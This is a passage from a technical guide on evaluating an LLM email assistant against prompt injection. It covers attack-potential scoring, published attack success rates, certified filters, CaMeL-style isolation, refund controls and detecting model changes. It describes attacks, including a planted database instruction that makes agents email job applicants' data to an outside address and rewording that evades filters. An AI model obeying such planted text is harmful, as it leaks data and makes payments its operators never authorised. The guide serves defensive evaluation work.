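A weakness is still more likely than not. A high starting probability seems reasonable for prompt injection, since OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved (The Decoder, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). If a team had broken only 4 of the 20 copies, the shop would have learned almost nothing.

Claims that an attack succeeded also need checking. In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and, according to SecurityWeek, concluded that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The shop could settle such a dispute by rerunning the attack if it had complete logs and a written definition of failure.

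### How Common Criteria rates an attack

Long before language models, security evaluators faced the problem that failing to find a weakness in a smartcard or firewall does not prove it has none. Common Criteria certificates therefore state only that a product resists attackers up to a specified level of effort, which the scheme calls attack potential.

Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) gives points for five factors:

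| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 10 for three months, 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Access to the product | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
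| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-made, 9 for several kinds of custom-made |

The evaluator adds up the points for each attack. A "basic" attacker can carry out an attack that totals 9 or less, while a total of 10 to 13 requires an "enhanced-basic" attacker, 14 to 19 a "moderate" one and 20 to 24 a "high" one. To be certified against high attackers, a product must have no workable attack that scores below 25.

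According to Ruiz Gualda (2009) in *The public domain*, developers use the scale to state which attackers they expect, and evaluators use it to test whether the product resists attackers of that strength. If an evaluator finds an attack that such attackers could carry out, the developer has to change the product or the conditions of its use.

The general method allows the factors to be refined for each technology. EURO MILS's *Addendum to CEM* refines them for systems that separate programs with different security levels on one computer, following earlier refinements for smartcards and payment terminals. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), the EU's guidance for smartcards, has evaluators rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it.

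Some schemes also fix the evaluator's effort in advance. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* outlines a European standard that lists the skills evaluators need and the estimated work for each task, so a laboratory can plan an evaluation of fixed length. The standard includes methods for calculating attack potential.

### Whether a limit on effort can serve for models

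The email assistant earns no points on this scale for access, because anyone can write to it, or for equipment, because an attacker needs only an ordinary computer. If an expert without inside knowledge needs a month to find a text that works, the attack scores 6 for expertise and 4 for time. The total of 10 is just enough to put it out of reach of a basic attacker. If somebody then packages the expert's method in a program that finds such texts in an afternoon, a layman can carry out the attack within a day, and the score drops to zero although the assistant has not changed.

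Certified hardware also becomes less resistant as attack tools improve, but a new attack on a chip may still require a laboratory and a physical card. A planted text can spread without any similar requirement. Once it is public, other attackers can use it without the effort of finding it, so the smartcard guidance's separate rating for repeating an attack is more relevant to the shop, and would be close to zero for most planted texts.

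The points for knowledge can drop just as suddenly. If the shop keeps the assistant's instructions secret, an attack that requires them might score 7 points, but it loses those points once a customer extracts the instructions and posts them online. And if the assistant runs on a model with downloadable weights, an attacker can practise on a private copy, where the shop can't see the attempts.

The scale also treats an attack as either working or not. An attack on a model may work only some of the time, so a tester has to add a success rate. One solution is to convert the rate into a number of attempts and count them as part of the access an attacker needs. A text that works 1% of the time takes 299 independent attempts for a 95% chance of success, and one that works 0.01% of the time takes about 30,000. The difference matters only if something stops the attacker from making that many attempts,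 so limits on email volume may become a condition of approval.

Even so, a limit on effort gives the shop more information than the phrase "red-teamed with no critical findings", which leaves out who searched and for how long. The shop could write that three teams, each with two experienced testers, spent 40 hours and used up to 5,000 emails looking for planted texts, could see the replies but not the instructions, and found none that succeeded in more than 1% of reruns. A reader can compare that effort with the effort a likely attacker would make. But the statement describes a search at a particular date, and it goes out of date faster than a similar statement about a smartcard.

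### What system cards report

AI developers publish system cards with new models to report their test results. Anthropic's cards have given prompt-injection results by number of attempts, so a buyer can see how quickly an attacker's chance of success rises with repeated tries.

The clearest curve is for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every goal had been equally hard, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. From 10 to 100 attempts, the share of unreached goals fell from 66.4% to 37%, a factor of 1.8. If the scaling law of Feng and colleagues holds, another tenfold increase in attempts would reduce that share by about the same factor, giving a success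 rate of about 79% with 1,000 attempts. Rival models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, had success rates of up to 92% in the same benchmark.

Later cards give results for different uses of the model. The technology news site VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), and in VentureBeat's later coverage the coding figures for Opus 4.8 appeared. The Decoder gives the results of a general Gray Swan test for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5:

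| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | 7.03% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 1 | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, general Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

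Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding but failed to resist most attacks while operating a screen, so a buyer who reads only one row could misjudge how secure the model is. Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.6 against attacks while coding. However, the two figures come from different cards and the attacks may have differed in strength, so the gap alone does not show that Opus 4.8 is weaker.

Opus 5 (July 2026) did best in the browser, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, that result would be compatible with an average failure rate of up to 2.3%. Anthropic describes the model as nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software, but the shop's assistant may not include the same safeguards.

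Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported in September that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. These agent tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 is in some respects more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

Other developers' models are harder to compare. In February 2026, VentureBeat found no attack success rates by number of attempts in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 or Google's model card for Gemini 3. A buyer considering a newer model from either company should ask for the success rate at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, along with the type of attacker and the safeguards used in the test.

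Opus 5's published rate of 2.0% can't be compared directly with the shop's tolerance of 0.1%, because the first covers 15 attempts and the second covers one. If all goals in the Gray Swan test were equally hard, 2.0% at 15 attempts would mean 0.13% per attempt. If attacks always succeeded on the first attempt for 2% of the goals and never succeeded for the rest, the rate would be 2% per attempt. The true average lies between these, so even the lowest estimate is slightly above the shop's tolerance. The shop's refund cap and filters could bring its rate below the bare model's, while badly written instructions could raise it.

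## Guarantees that do not rest on sampling

However many trials the shop runs or teams it hires, someone may later find a planted text that works every time. Only a proof can rule that out for a whole set of inputs. Researchers have proved such worst-case guarantees for small neural networks. With a language model, it is more promising to try to prove guarantees about the ordinary code around it.

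### Proofs about small networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In an early prototype, neural networks took in the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, then advised either "clear of conflict" or a turn. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined 45 of these networks, each with 300 internal nodes.

"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" states each requirement for an aircraft collision-avoidance system as a rule for every input in a region. One rule is that a network must never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruding aircraft is directly ahead. The paper proves this rule for all 42 networks it checks. Millions of simulated encounters could not have proved it, because a failing input might lie between two tested ones.

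Each node adds up weighted values from the previous layer and replaces a negative total with zero. Specifying which nodes output zero reduces the network to linear equations, and a standard algorithm can then check whether any input in the region breaks the rule. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so Reluplex leaves the combination open at first. It searches for an input that breaks the rule, corrects inconsistent node values, and splits the problem into two cases only when it has to. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input in the region breaks the rule.

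The method is still slow. Checking one rule on 41 networks took more than four and a half days of computing, and the search timed out on four other networks.

A proof is also useful only if the rule it checks is the right one. Of 36 networks, 35 broke one rule, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, so the rule had been too strict. Another search found a real fault, which the developers planned to fix by retraining the network. The proofs cover only the networks, so they do not show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision.

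Checking such rules is an NP-complete problem, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand nodes. They also describe an exact method for calculating how often a network fails, which took hours on networks the size of ACAS Xu's and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones. A language model has billions of parameters and runs once for every token, so a proof about a single reply might have to cover hundreds of runs.

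Even with unlimited computing power, the shop would have no rule to prove. "The intruder is closer than a certain distance" is a condition on a few numbers, but nobody can write a similar formula for "this email contains planted text". Because the assistant's output is random, the proof would also have to bound the probability of a wrongful refund instead of excluding one particular output.

### Certificates for limited changes

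A narrower guarantee covers every small change to one known input. Katz and colleagues tried this on five inputs to an ACAS Xu network. For one, they proved in about four hours that no change of up to 0.1 in any input value would alter the network's advice. For another, they found that a change of 0.05 was enough to alter it.

Randomized smoothing extends such guarantees to much larger networks, such as those that classify photographs. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the network's most common answer. A slightly altered image produces nearly the same set of noisy copies, so if the majority is large enough, no change below a calculated size can reverse it. The guarantee covers every such change, but it holds only at a given confidence level because the software estimates the majority from a sample.

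Guarantees that cover only small changes to an input suit photographs better than prompts, since an attacker can add more text than the original request contained. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a procedure that provides a certificate for added text using a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. For text added at the end, the procedure removes the last token, then the last two, up to d tokens. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

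If the attacker added no more than d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful request. The procedure therefore catches at least as many attacked requests as the filter catches without an attack:

share of attacked requests caught ≥ share of original requests caught

This guarantee holds for every addition of up to d tokens, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A filter based on Llama 2 caught 92% of 520 harmful requests, so the certified rate is 92%. A smaller classifier trained for the task caught all 120 requests in its test, but by the 3/n rule it could still miss up to about 2.5% of similar requests. The proof covers the added text, but the filter's accuracy on new requests still has to be estimated from a sample.

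The cost depends on where the attacker can add text. For a prompt of 100 tokens, of which up to 20 may be the attacker's, the procedure has to check:

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

With the small classifier, checking for just six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. Kumar and colleagues offer faster versions without the guarantee. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, and it caught more than 90% of prompts from one known attack method.

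More checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. When the procedure checked for up to 20 tokens at the end, it wrongly rejected about 2% of harmless prompts with the small classifier and 3% with Llama 2. At 2%, the shop would hold back about 4,000 harmless emails a month.

The certificate would not help the shop much anyway, because it does not cover longer additions, rewordings or requests that the filter fails to recognise, and an attacker who writes to the shop can reword the entire planted text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested rewording against PIGuard, an uncertified classifier built to detect planted text. PIGuard blocked all of a benchmark's fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of attacks worked when a program rewrote the texts using only feedback on which attempts had succeeded.

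### Enforcing the rule in ordinary code

Web developers assume that anything a visitor types into a form may be hostile, so their code checks it before acting on it. The shop can treat the model's commands in the same way. The model proposes a refund by supplying an order number and an amount, and ordinary code decides whether to pay:

| Condition for paying | Where the code gets the facts |
|---|---|
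| The order belongs to the customer who is asking | Order database and customer login |
| All refunds on the order, including this one, total no more than the price paid | Payment records |
| The goods have come back | Warehouse records |
| The money returns to the card or account that paid | Payment provider |
| The day's automatic refunds total no more than $2,000 | Payment records |

The model must have no way to change these records or limits. If the code is correct, no email can make the assistant break the conditions, whatever the temperature or seed. The guarantee also holds if the model is replaced, because it does not depend on how the model behaves.

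The first condition needs a login, or a confirmation link sent to the address on file, because anyone can forge the sender's address on an email. The daily limit caps the loss from any attack the other conditions miss, although an attacker could use it up deliberately and make genuine customers wait. The code will also block some reasonable refunds, such as one for a lamp that arrives broken and isn't worth sending back, so a member of staff has to approve those.

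Code can prevent most disclosures too. It can limit the order lookup to the logged-in customer's records, so the model never receives other customers' records and can't disclose them. It can also limit the mail program to sending replies to that customer's address on file. But a customer's own order can contain someone else's information, such as a delivery note that reads "left with Mrs Hill at number 12", and code has no simple way to detect this.

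### CaMeL

The shop can list its conditions in advance because its assistant does only a few things. An office assistant that gets different tasks every day needs a more general method. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes one called CaMeL. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's suggestion to split an agent between two models. A privileged model plans actions but never reads untrusted material, while a quarantined model reads that material but can't use any tools.

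Suppose a user asks the agent to find the notes from a meeting and send a summary to a colleague. The privileged model sees only this request and a description of the tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them and emails the result to the colleague. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program. Text planted in the notes can distort the summary, but it can't add a second recipient or another step.

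In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) use the term "control-flow integrity" to mean that untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches the interpreter follows but can't create new ones.

A distorted value can still do harm within a legitimate program, for example by putting private data into an email. The interpreter therefore labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against security policies written as short Python functions. One policy might block an email that contains private data if the recipient isn't allowed to read that data.

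CaMeL suits the shop's assistant less well, because the untrusted email is also the request. The shop would have to write the program itself, with steps to extract the order number and the type of request, look up the order, and follow the branch for that type. Planted text could still make the quarantined model report a complaint as a refund request, and the program would then follow its refund branch as normal, so the shop would still need its refund conditions.

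The *AutoDojo* results suggest that this problem is general. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and left the agent to follow whatever instructions it found in the material it read, which is how an email assistant normally works.

### Attacks that remain, and the cost in useful work

Some of CaMeL's weaknesses come from its design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of Python, such as errors that change the order in which a program runs, make CaMeL's plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. CaMeL checks its policies only while a plan is running, so it may detect a forbidden step after completing earlier ones. *CaMeLoT* proposes checking the plan before it runs.

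Connecting several agents can defeat the separation completely. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator took the user's request, a second agent read a database and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague over Slack, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

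The first two agents followed their plans, but the coordinator put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its privileged model added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They argue that, under mild assumptions, any system in which protected agents call one another in this way loses the guarantee as soon as one tool returns untrusted data.

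The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels, and the values never reach the receiving agent's privileged model. In a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is an average over the benchmark's attacks, and the job-applicant attack shows that anyone who looked for the gap in per-agent CaMeL could exploit it.

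A design argument can also make a small test more convincing. In another experiment, the researchers used CaMeL to defend against an attack that tricks a database agent into reading private records, and all five attempts failed. Five failed attempts alone would be compatible with an attack success rate of up to 45%. The design is stronger evidence, because the agent's privileged model never reads the planted text and so can't respond to it.

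These designs leave some legitimate tasks unfinished, for instance when the next step depends on something the privileged model isn't allowed to read. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss from CaMeL as fairly modest for a single agent. Multi-CaMeL also causes a loss, which tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones. Ma, Li and colleagues tested ten defences, including filters, added instructions and restrictions on what the agent can do, and found that most were either insecure or prevented a lot of useful work. Some of the restrictions held up against adaptive attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, five defences kept the success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks near zero, but adaptive attacks got through all of them except Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use.

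### Proving the surrounding code correct

All of these guarantees assume that the surrounding code has no exploitable bugs. Until recently, proving that took experts years, so few organisations tried. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

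The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a proof that no input under 64 MB could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 tests and took a few weeks.

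OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines, too many for a person to read. A small program called a kernel checks every step instead, and rejects a proof if Claude has made a mistake in it. During this work, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

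Code that never crashes would not be enough for the shop, since it could still pay the wrong refund. The shop would need a proof that its code follows its refund conditions. Claude produced a proof of this kind for the Linux kernel's zlib code, showing that it follows the written specification of zlib, a widely used compression format.

The Anthropic proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a simplified model of a RISC-V computer. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, the security firm Zellic published a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip (2026) believes it is the first of its kind (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

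As proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the main difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus warn in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a checked proof covers only its own specification and model of the system. Suppose the shop specifies that no refund may exceed the price of the order. Code that refunds an $80 order twice, for $160 in total, satisfies that specification. The condition in the shop's table avoids this mistake by limiting the total refunded for an order. But if the shop handles two emails about the same order at once, the code may read the payment record for both before either refund appears in it, and then issue both refunds. A proof for a single-threaded program would not cover that case.

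### What code cannot enforce

Code can enforce a requirement if it can decide whether to allow an action using facts that neither the model nor the attacker can change. For the email assistant, that leaves:

| Requirement | What code can enforce | What still needs trials or people |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above the price paid | All of it | Nothing, if the code and records are correct |
| No refund for a false claim of damage | A limit on the amount | Judging whether the claim is true |
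| No disclosure of another customer's data | Access to records and the reply address | Names in notes and forwarded messages |
| No links to fraudulent sites | A list of permitted addresses | Instructions to visit a site, given in words |
| No misleading advice | Standard wording for facts such as return deadlines | Everything the model writes freely |

Misleading advice is the hardest to prevent because the harm is in the meaning of the text. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the return period has ended, it is still sending a permitted reply to a permitted address. The shop could add the correct deadline automatically, but the model might contradict it in the next sentence. A second model could check the replies, but it would make mistakes too, which the shop would have to measure by sampling.

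Once attackers learn that the code blocks their refunds, they will switch to requests it can't block, such as asking for names from delivery notes. The shop should therefore run its 2,995 trials on attacks the code can't block, and use ordinary tests to check that it blocks the others.

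## Deciding, setting conditions and renewing approval

Suppose the shop has tested the email assistant on 2,995 fresh hostile emails without a failure, so the assistant meets the criterion. Programmers also confirmed that the code never refunds more than a customer paid for an order and stops automatic refunds at $2,000 a day. But the test can't show that the assistant's failure rate is much below the 0.1% tolerance, and at 0.1% an attacker who sends 100 emails has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

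The shop should write its decision rule before the test, while nobody knows which rule would favour the assistant. It could choose this one:

| Decision | When the shop makes it | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The assistant meets the criterion, and the shop can bear the harm from a persistent attacker | A planted text that works repeatedly, or a change to the component |
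| Accept with conditions | The assistant meets the criterion, but the shop can bear the harm only if something limits the attempts or the damage | For full acceptance, 29,956 clean trials, which would cut the 9.5% to 1%; for rejection, a condition that turns out not to work |
| Reject | Any of the 2,995 trials fails, or the refund code has a bug | A repaired version that passes on fresh emails |

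The shop should accept the assistant with conditions. The criterion limits the risk from one hostile email, but attackers can send as many as they like. The code limits how much they can take in refunds, but it doesn't limit which names the assistant might reveal from a delivery note.

Adding conditions can't turn a failed test into a pass. With one failure in 2,995 trials, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.16%, which is above the 0.1% limit. If the shop then has staff check every refund, the true rate may well fall below that limit, but the assistant with reviewers is a different component, which the shop would have to test separately.

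### How conditions change the risk

The expected loss from an attacker is

number of attempts × chance of success per attempt × loss per success

Blocking senders reduces the number of attempts. If the shop recognises every hostile email and blocks a sender after five, the attacker's chance of success falls from 9.5% to 0.5%. If its filter recognises only half of them, the attacker gets ten attempts on average and a 1% chance. An attacker with 20 addresses still gets at least 100 attempts, and one whose wording evades the filter is never blocked. Counting attempts per customer account with a paid order makes the limit harder to avoid, because the attacker then has to buy something for each new account.

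Capping each refund reduces the loss from each successful attack. Suppose the code pays at most $50 without staff approval. If attacks succeed at the tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails in a day can expect one wrongful refund, worth up to $50. An attacker who has found a text that works every time could take $50,000 with the same number of emails, but the daily limit caps the loss at $2,000.

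Human review reduces the chance that an attack succeeds. If staff stop nine out of ten wrongful refunds, a success rate of 0.1% falls to 0.01%, provided that the attacks that fool the assistant don't also tend to fool the staff. Reviewers should therefore see the order record rather than the assistant's summary of the case. Their attention may lapse, because the work is tedious and wrongful refunds are rare. If a tenth of the shop's 200,000 monthly emails led to refunds, checking each for 30 seconds would take about 167 hours a month. At 100 hostile emails a month, reviewers would see a wrongful refund about once in ten months. The shop can measure what share of wrongful refunds they catch by adding fake ones to the queue.

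### Accepting the remaining risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after testing and after any conditions are applied. Someone has to accept it explicitly, because passing a test doesn't establish whether the organisation can tolerate the harm. In US federal agencies, a senior official does this by signing an authorization to operate. In a guide for government software teams, Butler and Douglas describe this authorization as a decision to let the system run and to accept the risk to the agency, individuals and the nation.

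The person who signs the approval should have the authority to stop the system and be accountable for the losses. At the shop, that could be the head of customer service for refunds, with the data protection officer's agreement for disclosures. Neither the developer nor the tester should sign, because the developer has an interest in approval and the tester would be judging the value of their own work.

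*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a 2025 White House budget office memorandum, requires agency policies to let agency heads delegate accountability for accepting risk to appropriate officials. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the assessment for high-impact AI must include a review by someone who did not develop it, a schedule for reassessment, and a signed acceptance from the person who takes the risk. The shop's record could contain:

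- the criterion and the exact configuration tested
- the number of trials, every failure, and the reason for any excluded trial
- the time, skill and access of the people who searched for attacks
- each condition of use, and who keeps it working
- the remaining risk in figures, and the risks that nobody measured
- any objections from the testers
- the events that suspend the approval, its expiry date and the signature

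The signatory should see that an attacker with 100 attempts may have a 9.5% chance of success, that refund losses can reach $2,000 a day, and that no similar limit applies to the harm from a disclosure. Stating that "the residual risk is low" would not be enough without these details.

### Retesting after a repair

Suppose an earlier version of the assistant always failed on one planted text in 1,000 and never on the others. The shop found three such texts in its test, and a developer added a filter that blocks them. If the shop reruns the same 2,995 emails, the repaired version will pass, even though it still has an almost 0.1% chance of failing on a new email. Testing on 2,995 new emails would reveal the problem about 95% of the time.

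Held-back inputs show whether a repair works beyond the examples that prompted it. The testers could write 100 variations of a successful attack text, give the developers 41 at random and keep 59. If none of the 59 succeeds against the repaired assistant, the success rate for variations of that kind is below about 5%, at 95% confidence. The testers should replace any held-back text the developers have seen, because the developers may fit the next repair to it.

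Even a general repair can weaken the assistant elsewhere, so the shop also needs a new full test. Repeated submissions require longer tests, and a shop that expects several rounds of repairs should plan for this from the start. Its first test should require 3,688 clean trials instead of 2,995.

### Changes after approval

An approval applies to the configuration that the shop tested, and different changes call for different retests:

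| Change | What to do before using it |
|---|---|
| New model version | Repeat the search for attacks and the full test, and recalibrate any model grader |
| Edited instructions | Repeat the full test on fresh emails |
| New tool | Revise the definition of failure, add attack types, then repeat the full test |
| Changed refund code | Repeat the ordinary tests and any proofs |

The risks of new tools are easy to underestimate. If the shop lets the assistant change delivery addresses, an attacker can divert a parcel without causing a refund or a disclosure, and the trial would still pass under the old criterion.

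A one-sentence edit can also do unexpected damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction the company added to its coding agent in April 2026 to shorten replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline in quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days after releasing it. This problem didn't involve security, but a shop that retests only on its usual emails could miss a security problem in the same way.

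If a provider hosts the model, the shop may not know that anything has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and that at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

### Detecting a changed model from its outputs

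*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of replies token by token, one from a trusted copy of a model and one from a commercial service. If replies from the same source match more often than replies from different sources, the two sources probably run different models or settings. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024.

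The test was less reliable when other researchers used it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared smaller models with compressed versions of themselves and reports that the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, about the rate of false alarms. The test could also find large differences between genuine copies of one model running on different serving software.

Later methods extract more information from each request. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent such services the letter "x", asked for one token, and compared the average log probabilities over time. They measured accuracy as the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. Across 290 altered versions of five small models, the accuracy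 was 0.915 for their method and 0.670 for the 2024 test. They estimated that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the 2024 test.

The same team monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The method works only where a provider reveals token probabilities. On the marketplace OpenRouter, 23% of the services the team could reach did so.

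The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the text that a service returns. It looks for prompts on which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probability, so that even at temperature zero the service sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can make the service return the same one every time. The method scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.2 a year, while the next-best text-only method scored 0.61. In 23 days of monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One of these changes matched a provider's public notice that it had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a different model.

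Resellers are a further problem because they may never have served the model they advertise. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeats five questions 50 times each. The questions have no right answer, such as choosing a letter, number or colour. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the tester can check the model's identity by comparing its answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted service. For the four models in the paper's cost analysis, the method gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 per check. Changed settings could also trigger an alarm when the model was the right one.

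A provider that replaces the model for only some requests is harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a method that detected replacement of 30% of requests 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, for pairs of models that its questions could distinguish well enough. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a method that runs a local copy of the advertised model and counts replies that are unusually improbable under that copy. With 200 requests, it detected replacement of 10% of them at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. In one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the replacement. The method also can't check a model whose weights are secret.

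The shop can store a fingerprint on the day of its acceptance test and compare later answers with it. A daily check with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year, so it needs a much stricter threshold. An alarm is a reason to retest the assistant, because it doesn't show whether security improved or worsened. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove the assistant is safe. A change could make the model more likely to obey planted text without changing its answer about its favourite colour, and a dishonest provider could recognise the fingerprint questions and answer them with the model the shop originally tested.

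### Comparing two versions

A developer may want to know whether a new version is worse than the old one. For failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of trials for each version is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The first constant limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test, and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. Starting from a failure probability of 0.1%, the shop would need:

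| New failure probability | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 18,500 |
| 0.3% | about 6,200 |
| 1% | about 830 |

If the new version fails in 0.3% of trials, the shop would expect about 19 failures from it and 6 from the old version. An exact test suits such small counts better but needs somewhat more trials. Testing both versions would cost about $370 at 3 cents a trial, or $124,000 at $10.

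The shop doesn't need this comparison for approval. A version that fails 0.3% of the time has about a one in 8,000 chance of passing 2,995 fresh trials without a failure. The comparison takes more trials because it also has to measure the old version's failure rate, and because it is designed so that bad luck isn't mistaken for a higher failure rate in the new version.

Comparing versions is more useful for judging individual edits if the testers choose attacks that often work. Detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 10% to 20% takes only about 155 trials per version. The testers could use their strongest planted texts and count all the refund commands the model issues, including those the code would block.

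### Monitoring in service

*Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), quotes practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor AI systems after release. Rare security failures are hard to monitor partly because there are so few to observe. Suppose the assistant's failure probability rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. With 100 hostile emails a month, it will fail about once every three months. If the shop notices only half of the failures, it will wait nearly seven months on average for the first sign. Even if the rate jumps to 3%, the shop has a 22% chance of noticing nothing in the first month.

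For the same reason, a year with no noticed failures is weak evidence of a low failure rate. If the shop receives 1,200 hostile emails in a year and notices no failures, the rate of noticed failures is below about 0.25% at 95% confidence. If the shop notices only half of all failures, the true rate could be up to 0.5%, five times the tolerance that the acceptance test supported.

User complaints can also be slow to reveal a problem. Anthropic began investigating reports about its coding agent in early March 2026, but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Refund problems are easier to detect because the shop can compare every payment with the order and warehouse records each night. For disclosures, it can repeat the acceptance test's check by inserting examples into copies of real replies.

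### Suspending and renewing the approval

Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, the official who authorised a system keeps reviewing its security and can withdraw the authorization once the risk is no longer acceptable. Reports to that official may follow a schedule, or an event may trigger them. The shop should agree on its triggers in advance, because staff who depend on the assistant will be reluctant to switch it off:

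| Event | Immediate response | Before normal service resumes |
|---|---|---|
| One confirmed wrongful refund or disclosure | Staff approve every action of that kind | Testers rerun the email 100 times, and developers repair any repeatable weakness |
| Two in one month | The assistant loses access to refunds and order records | A version passes the full test on fresh emails |
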